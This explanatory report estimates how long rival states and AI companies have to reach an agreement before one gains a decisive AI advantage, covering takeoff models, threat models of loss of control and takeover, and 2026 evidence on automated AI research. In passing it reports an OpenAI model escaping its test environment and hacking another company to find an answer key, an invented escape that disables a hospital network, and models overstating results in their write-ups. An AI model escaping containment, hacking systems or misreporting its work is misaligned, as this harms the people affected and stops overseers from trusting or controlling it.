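# How long the window for coordination lasts before a decisive AI advantage

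## What is the coordination window, and what opens and closes it?

The coordination window is the period when rival states or AI companies can still reach an agreement that changes how they develop advanced AI. It opens when such an agreement becomes urgent and closes when one could no longer alter the outcome, for instance because one rival is so far ahead that it has no reason to sign. Most writing on the subject is about the United States and China, and the companies there that train the most capable models.

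Rivals have made agreements about dangerous technology before. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), cites the US–Soviet limits on strategic arms and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, both of which rested on terms each party could verify. Plan A, a comparable proposal for AI from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

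Coordination is difficult because a country that slows down alone exposes itself to its rival. But racing is also risky for the countries involved. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three risks: a rival may overtake, the competition may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of systems far more intelligent than people. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks but not the third. Unlike missiles, AI systems also help to build their successors, so the months available for diplomacy may shrink as the technology improves.

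### The window and the usable window

If O is the opening date and C the closing date, the length of the window is W = C − O. Negotiators never get all of it. Some time passes before governments recognise the danger (call it r), and more passes while they build an agreement (b), which means negotiating terms, counting chips and setting up inspections. What remains is the usable window:

U = C − O − r − b

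A negative U means that the agreement would arrive too late, however long W looked at the start.

There is reason to think b is large. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent help might not speed this up much. They add that some opportunities are rare. They expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. A government that waits until the problem is acute may miss the chance to write the rules.

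Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US company that makes the Claude models, uses "window" in a different sense, to mean the time in which the United States and its allies can lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but holds that they go best when the US is well ahead. Using this window to build a lead can make an agreement harder to reach, because as the lead grows, the follower has less to offer and the leader has less need to seek a deal.

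### Milestones of AI capability

Dates for the window's opening and closing usually refer to a scale of milestones. The most common scale comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading AI project's coding and so replace its entire coding staff. In 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a plainer test, which is met when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This test could be met earlier, because a company might value its AI above its engineers while the engineers still did some work that the AI could not.

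Besides coding, research requires choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results, a skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete within the project. A Superintelligent AI Researcher exceeds the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.

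The remaining milestones concern general ability. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. In the model, that margin is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The project describes its treatment of the step from research skill to general ability as very rough.

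Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to AI that far exceeds human experts. Forecasts usually start it at the Automated Coder, but their endpoints vary. Gan stops at TED-AI, while the AI Futures Project also gives figures up to superintelligence. Two forecasts of "takeoff length" may therefore differ only because they use different endpoints. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from a takeoff of months to an acceleration that stalls until more computing power arrives.

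### What could open it

One candidate for the window's opening is the automation of AI research, with the Automated Coder as the marker. The argument is that a small lead or a small error matters more once AI speeds up its own development. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, examined this case in 2026. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far that would accelerate AI or what dangers it would bring. It still favoured some preparation now, so that governments can slow development later if they choose. An opening date chosen on these grounds marks when the danger may begin, but politicians may not have noticed anything by then.

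A public incident is easier to see. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how an OpenAI model in 2026 exploited unknown software flaws to escape its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. But a warning does not determine how people respond. Anthropic describes its own model, Mythos Preview, as a wake-up call. The makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In response, Anthropic urges tighter export controls and a longer American lead.

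Of the events that could mark the opening of the window, governments recognizing the risks comes latest and is closest to action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the US and China as the essential parties and expects other countries to join once they understand the risks better. This is a hope about how governments will learn, and the paper gives no date for it.

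These events all affect how urgent an agreement is. Gan shows that there can also be an earliest date at which an agreement is feasible. In one version of the model, a race begun at the start of a pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching its rival cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and both sides have reason to comply only from then until month 10.4. The inputs are illustrative, but the result goes against the common assumption that an earlier agreement is always easier to maintain.

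### What could close it

Coordination is urgent because the window could close when one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this term in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary by Katja Grace (2014), gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The holder need not use this advantage, and Bostrom treats separately whether it would go on to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

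The closing date is hard to fix because a decisive advantage is defined relative to everyone else's defences and depends on who controls the AI as well as how capable it is. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require more than the power to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from attack. Grace points out that AI could outperform the whole of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage if many different parties controlled the copies. No capability milestone, including superintelligence, therefore marks the closing date by itself. The speed of takeoff also matters, because when progress accelerates, a project that starts only slightly behind can be far inferior by the time the leader finishes.

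Loss of human control would close the window for everyone, including the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert views and identifies a main disagreement over whether to expect this or domination by one state. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think that the first to build superintelligence will control it and prevail over all others. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace but think that nobody will control it. A third view, the "replacement doctrine", holds that AI will take over much human work without giving any one actor supremacy or ending human civilisation. In that case the window would not close suddenly. Anthropic likewise cautions against picturing a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

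Lock-in is the broadest category and covers any situation that has become very hard to reverse, whatever the cause. A victorious state could impose it, but it could also result from habit, commercial interest or a badly drafted treaty.

All three can take effect before anyone sees them. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues for planning around the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so, which might come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his cases, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make its goals safe), others are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them. It is already too late to prevent a takeover, though the takeover itself may take years. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money throughout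 the economy that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, which requires hardly any general capability, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously.

The window for agreement closes no later than the point of no return, after which nothing can help. It may close earlier, while other remedies, such as better safety research, still have some effect. In the persuasion case, it could close before the Automated Coder exists, so a window counted from that milestone would never open. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may be lost gradually over several years, in which case any single closing date is a simplification.

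### Four clocks that are easy to confuse

Estimates of "how long we have" often measure different things. Gan's model contains the four quantities that people most often confuse. Its numbers, several of which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real country.

| Clock | What it measures | Value in Gan's main scenario |
|---|---|---|
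| Takeoff length | Time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI | 18 months at full speed |
| Raw lead | How many months ago the leader was where the follower is now | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | How many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped | 12 months |
| Response window | Time to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement, before the breach succeeds | 12 months at the start of a pause, 5.7 after two years |

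Catching up takes twice as long as the raw lead here because the follower relies on diffusion, which is what it gains from the leader's knowledge through publication, copying or theft. Diffusion supplies about 81 percent of the follower's progress at the outset. When the leader stops, the follower continues its own research but has less and less left to copy, so its progress slows toward the end. Catching up can also take less time than the raw lead. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no reliance on diffusion would close the same six-month lead in 4.4 months, because it has more computing power now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

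The response window exists only once the sides have an agreement that one of them could break. In Gan's scenario, it equals the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. The table sets the restart time at zero, but a two-month restart would cut the initial window from 12 months to 10. The window shrinks during a pause, even though neither side's AI improves, because data centres keep growing and a secret programme launched later starts from the same capability with more computing power.

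Breakout time, a term from nuclear diplomacy, is closely related to Gan's response window. *AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, cites the 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It recommends a target of two to three years for AI, so that slow institutions would still have a year if the estimate proved too generous. Breakout time ends at a dangerous level of capability, whereas Gan's response window ends when the cheat overtakes the leader.

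These measures are different from the coordination window. Takeoff length equals the window's length only if we define the window as opening at the Automated Coder and closing at the end of takeoff.

### An invented example

Suppose a leading American company reaches the Automated Coder in month 0. In month 6 one of its systems escapes from a test and disables a hospital network, which makes news worldwide. In month 15 the American and Chinese governments publicly accept that the race endangers them both. By month 18 the company's engineers can no longer understand or correct the AI systems that run its research, though nobody outside the company notices. By month 24 armies and ministries depend on those systems too heavily to withdraw them. In month 30 the systems, acting in America's name, could disable every rival's defences.

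The same history gives nine different windows, in months:

| Opening event | Closes with loss of control (month 18) | Closes with lock-in (month 24) | Closes with decisive strategic advantage (month 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (month 0) | 18 | 24 | **30** |
| Public incident (month 6) | **12** | 18 | 24 |
| Recognition by governments (month 15) | **3** | 9 | 15 |

Three analysts could report 30, 12 and 3 months without disagreeing about a single event.

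Suppose the agreement takes nine months to build once the governments accept the danger, so that it takes effect in month 24. That is six months early if the window closes in month 30 and six months late if it closes in month 18. These results don't depend on which event opens the window, because an earlier opening lengthens the window and the delay before recognition by the same amount. With a close in month 30, counting from the Automated Coder gives 30 − 15 − 9 = 6, and counting from recognition gives 15 − 0 − 9 = 6. But if officials had drafted the terms and tested the inspections beforehand, and so cut the nine months to two, the agreement would have taken effect in month 17, one month before the engineers lost control.

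## Has AI research automation gone far enough to open the window?

AI already does much of the routine work of AI research at the leading American companies, and it has probably made at least one of them noticeably faster. But no company has shown that it could manage without human coders. The window opened in the summer of 2026 if a serious public incident is enough to open it, but it has not opened yet if that takes the Automated Coder.

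The evidence covers how much research work AI does, how good its research judgement is, and how fast research moves overall. The amount of work is the easiest to measure and has grown fastest. Overall speed matters most for coordination, because a small lead becomes hard to close only if AI speeds up research overall.

### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A lenient rater would inflate both figures, so the rise is probably more reliable than the level. People supervised the work that Claude led, so the estimate does not show that Claude can replace its supervisors.

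Anthropic has also compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In each case, though, a person had already chosen the project and brought it to that point.

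OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, measures how much its research organisation uses AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading this as a threefold gain in research speed. Eight hours of an agent's time add the same amount to the total whether the agent finds an improvement or reaches a dead end.

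OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at tasks whose outcome could be determined, and grouped those tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

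The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed without help. In October they completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Researchers chose tasks they thought worth delegating, which are likely to be easier for AI than research as a whole.

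### Can AI choose experiments and invent methods?

A company with unlimited coding labour and poor ideas would waste its computing power, so weak research taste could hold back automation even after coding is solved. Two tests of this skill from October 2026 give quite different impressions.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tests models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent runs the experiments so that differences in coding ability don't affect the comparison. The standard for each task is the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. Efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was smooth, models matched the best human attempts about three and a half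 months before reaching Opus 5.5's score.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agent's score is the improvement from its technique as a percentage of the improvement from the human one. If the human technique raised performance by 20 points and the agent's raised it by 3, the agent would score 15 percent.

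That was the best result. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human technique, so their scores are little evidence that models can invent such a technique themselves.

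The two results are compatible. TasteVal supplies a question and rewards efficient investigation of it, while InnovationEval requires the model to find an idea worth investigating. The two evaluations also tested different models. InnovationEval's standard is demanding in that it compares each model with a single human success. Most human attempts to invent a training method would presumably also fall short of a published one. The overstated write-ups are a more practical obstacle to automation, because a company that cannot trust its agents' reports must have people check them.

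### Why more output does not bring equally fast research

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the research process by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. If the steps happen one after another, the overall speed-up is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of research time and becomes eight times as fast, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. As AI improves at coding, the steps it cannot do take up a growing share of the time and limit further gains.

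Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. The news site Tokenfeed reports that the company measured an eightfold rise in lines of code but thought this almost certainly overstated its productivity gain. A survey of 130 employees put the gain at fourfold, and Anthropic believed the true number was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company, in its August risk report, judged that AI had significantly sped up internal research but had not yet doubled its speed.

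The share of tasks that agents complete can also overstate how much time they save, because someone has to check the results. A researcher might give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. If the agents succeed at 46, the researcher does the other 54 by hand, which takes 162 hours. If checking each of the 100 results takes half an hour, the total is 212 hours and the work goes 1.4 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, the total is 312 hours, which is longer than doing every task by hand. In practice, a failed attempt may still contain something useful, which would improve these figures.

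Computing power also limits how much AI can speed up AI research, because ideas and code are of little use until they are tested, and testing new training methods requires chips. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its supply of computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the record alone doesn't show how much AI contributed. Testing may be limiting science more widely too. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI but also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output.

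### Has research sped up overall?

The most direct outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusions (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research and observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

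When progress doubles, AI may have caused only part of the increase. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied half of the increase, the rate without this extra help would have been 1.5, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33. If AI supplied the whole increase, the factor would be 2. METR's central estimate therefore implies a factor between 1.33 and 2, which is consistent with Anthropic's August judgement.

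The estimate warrants caution, partly because outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

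The choice of baseline may matter too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score on it has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR's baseline begins about six months before that change. If Anthropic's models had followed these two rates, they would have averaged about 11.5 points a year over the baseline period, so continuing at 14 would look like a speed-up of 1.2 times. This could explain part of the measured acceleration, but far from all of it. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend. A few more releases would show whether the trend has become steeper.

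Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development in its October safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI was automating some components, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

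Seven weeks after Argon's release, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he credited it with better models and a faster launch schedule but did not claim that the process runs on its own.

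Both statements could be true, since AI may contribute to every stage of a model's development without making the whole process significantly faster. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, whereas the October report accompanied the first. But frequent releases are weak evidence of faster research, because they can make progress look faster even when it isn't. Epoch AI adjusts for this effect in its study of whether capabilities have accelerated. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but Kavukcuoglu's remarks are a reason to repeat those measurements on the later models.

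### When might the Automated Coder arrive?

In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his own, later forecast earlier by a similar amount. One reason was that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed. The Next Web reports that the doubling time on METR's version of this measure has fallen from seven months to roughly four.

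The April forecasts were made before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which suggests earlier dates. Mowshowitz considers its findings several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario, in which a superhuman coder appears in March 2027. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Full self-improvement requires more than automated coding, so the Automated Coder would presumably arrive even sooner on that extrapolation.

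In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would still work under human supervision, so building it would not necessarily mean reaching the Automated Coder milestone.

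These dates are a poor basis for scheduling diplomacy. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half within a few months, which is as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's main scenario. Governments that planned to begin talks a fixed time before the Automated Coder would have had to reschedule them after one update.

### Which opening events have happened?

The Automated Coder does not yet exist by its strict definition. OpenAI's agents fail at most inference coding tasks, and people still steer or contribute to most code changes at Google DeepMind. The plainer test, whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI, is harder to judge. A company whose AI writes most of its code would lose a lot by giving it up, even if the AI still needed direction. Published figures on code and tasks do not show which the company would rather give up. The strongest evidence may also be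 confidential, as it was at Anthropic.

In a public incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is the escape from a test environment that Kokotajlo describes. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, but it did not stop all research. The incident changed one company's behaviour for a short time, which is much less than an agreement between rivals.

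Many insiders think it is time to prepare. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. These people see the technology before the public does. But the signatories chose to sign, so we can't infer from the letter what AI researchers in general believe, and someone could support it as a precaution while expecting the Automated Coder to be years away.

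This evidence does least to show that governments have recognised the danger. Measurements of research automation can show officials that it is approaching, but only if they see them. OpenAI argued in September that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and promised to keep doing so even without a requirement. For now, much of what governments could learn about whether the window is opening depends on what the companies choose to publish.

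## How long might AI take to go from automated coding to superintelligence?

Forecasts for the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence range from a few months to well over three years. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about whether, once AI does its own research, each doubling of research speed takes less or more time than the one before. That depends on how fast AI's research taste improves and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows its research. In November 2026, METR's findings at Anthropic led several forecasters to expect a shorter takeoff, an earlier one, or both.

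### Early views of takeoff speed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom argued that a slow takeoff leaves time for new institutions and treaties, while a fast one ends before anyone can deliberate. In his simple model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Later models mostly specify how effort and difficulty change.

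In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that change would be gradual, because before anyone builds an AI able to transform the economy, someone will have built a slightly worse one that already has large effects. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could still come soon, but it gives governments more warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. This forecast is about dates, and it could hold even if change has been as continuous as he predicted.

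Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model quantifies this process. According to the AI Futures Project, the model splits AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) AI needs to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. Automation speeds up research, so the remaining progress takes less time. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated data the model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

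### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses the same formulas throughout, but what limits progress changes at two milestones, which divide the model into three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model extends the trend in METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and assumes the Automated Coder arrives when AI can complete tasks of a certain length. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that longer tasks become progressively easier to master. This stage determines when takeoff starts.

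The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI can now do the coding, but people are still better at choosing experiments, so the stage lasts until AI matches their research taste. It is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, and if that taste then improves quickly.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. If the gains from taste outweigh this growing difficulty, research keeps accelerating even without extra chips or better coding, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Otherwise, the acceleration fades unless more computing power arrives. Better coding contributes less and less at this stage because the project has far more programmers than chips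 to run their experiments.

### Does each doubling come sooner than the last?

One number, b, summarises the balance between taste and difficulty. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI multiplies the speed of AI research, and b is the time one doubling of uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. (This b is unrelated to the time needed to build an agreement.) Doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if b is below 1, while doublings get longer if b is above 1.

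If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take:

T = d × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

Suppose superintelligence is five doublings away and the first takes 4 months. At b = 0.7 the doublings last 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 and 1 months, about 11 in all. At b = 1.2 they last 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 and 8.3 months, about 30 in all. The number of doublings is an assumption too, and it matters far more when b is high:

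| Ratio b | Five doublings | Ten doublings | Five doublings if added chips also double research speed every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 1.0 | 20 months | 40 months | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 30 months | 104 months | 17 months |

Doubling the distance to superintelligence adds only two months at b = 0.7, but more than six years at b = 1.2. At b = 0.7, even an unlimited number of doublings would in theory take just over 13 months, although in reality progress would reach the limits of intelligence first.

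The last column shows why a forecast must account for growth in computing power as well as b. Extra computing power speeds up research whether or not the doublings would shorten without it, and it speeds up slow takeoffs most because they leave more time for data centres to grow. In this example, it reduces the gap between the fast and slow cases from 19 months to about 9.

The forecast behind *AI 2027* used a b of about 0.7 and assumed no growth in computing power. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced it with a model whose median case has a b of about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last if only taste is improving. In 38 percent of simulations, b is below 1 and doublings get faster, and in 17 percent it is below 0.7. The new model also gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the older model's median. The two 38 percent figures match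 by coincidence, because growing computing power can produce a fast takeoff even when b is above 1.

The two versions differ mainly in their forecasts of how quickly AI's research taste will improve. The older one derived that rate from a guess at how long human researchers would need, without AI help, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. The newer one bases it on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various past measures. That is a better basis, though AI's progress in other skills may be a poor guide to its progress in research taste.

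Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves disagree about the rate at which taste improves. Comparing their settings for the AI Futures Project in 2026, Lifland called this rate by far the most important parameter for takeoff. Kokotajlo's median for it was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model took one year to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Changing only this parameter to Lifland's 2.1 lengthened that to 1.75 years, which would allow nine more months for diplomacy. Researchers have only begun to measure this rate.

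### A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden ask how far AI could improve itself if its computing power never grew. Their central parameter, r, is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. (It is unrelated to the recognition delay in the formula for the usable window.)

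The link between r and b takes three steps. If each doubling of total effort produces r doublings of software, one doubling of software requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each successive doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But AI does the research, and AI that is twice as good gets through the work twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

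b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress is steady. The *AI 2027* forecast used values of r between 1.56 and 2.77, which correspond to a b between 0.78 and 0.64. Davidson and Houlden's central value of r is about 1.2, which gives a b of 0.89. At that rate, the five doublings in the example would take about 16 months. The AI Futures Model's median case has a b of 1.2, which corresponds to an r of 0.79. Davidson and Houlden's estimate therefore implies more acceleration from self-improvement on fixed hardware than the newer AI Futures Model does, but less than *AI 2027* does.

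By one estimate, a software explosion has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Turning these figures into a date for superintelligence also requires an estimate of how many years of ordinary progress separate it from automated research.

Davidson and Houlden convert improvements in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project objects to this because it thinks the quality of research decisions would drive any intelligence explosion and should be modelled directly. It also counts growth in computing power, which Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out. But holding computing power fixed gives a clearer answer to whether AI progress could accelerate without more chips.

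### A simpler model that leaves takeoff out

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and some of them have an alarming effect on its output. Thomas Kwa of METR found that a single one, which governs whether successive doublings of task length get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* sets out his alternative, which has eight parameters. In the main equation, the rate of improvement in software efficiency S is:

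S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on tasks that AI cannot yet do, so when f reaches 90 percent, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, while β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. The share f rises as software and chips improve, but never quite reaches 100 percent.

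The median simulation passes 99 percent automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations reach between 300 and 3,000 times the original research output. Kwa made three deliberately cautious assumptions: task lengths don't grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates all of research, and extra work on one research task can't make up for too little work on another. He concludes that any reasonable forecasting model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

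Kwa's METR note forecasts when AI will automate research, but not how long takeoff will last. The model has no separate term for research taste, and Kwa says takeoff could be faster than the model suggests if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. The model is still useful here because it shows that research can speed up hundreds of times over without an intelligence explosion. If the doublings never shorten, that speedup takes most of a decade, which leaves much longer for negotiation. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI automated hardly any research before 2025.

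### How the forecasts moved during 2026

With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's new model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 percent chance in under three. In the project's December 2025 account of the model, he raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model omits AI's contribution to designing and making chips and to automating the wider economy. These take longer than software improvements but could matter within a year or more. He also thought that AI projects with vast amounts of labour would move into research that needs fewer experiments.

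In the spring, forecasts for both the start and the end of takeoff moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030 and brought Kokotajlo's forward to mid-2028. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected gap between the milestones changed little.

Another way to forecast is to compare actual progress with a detailed scenario. *AI 2027* placed the whole takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Continuing at that pace would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they revised the figure to about 75 percent.

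METR's November findings changed the outlook more than either update did. METR thought that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI, which implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027* in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November.

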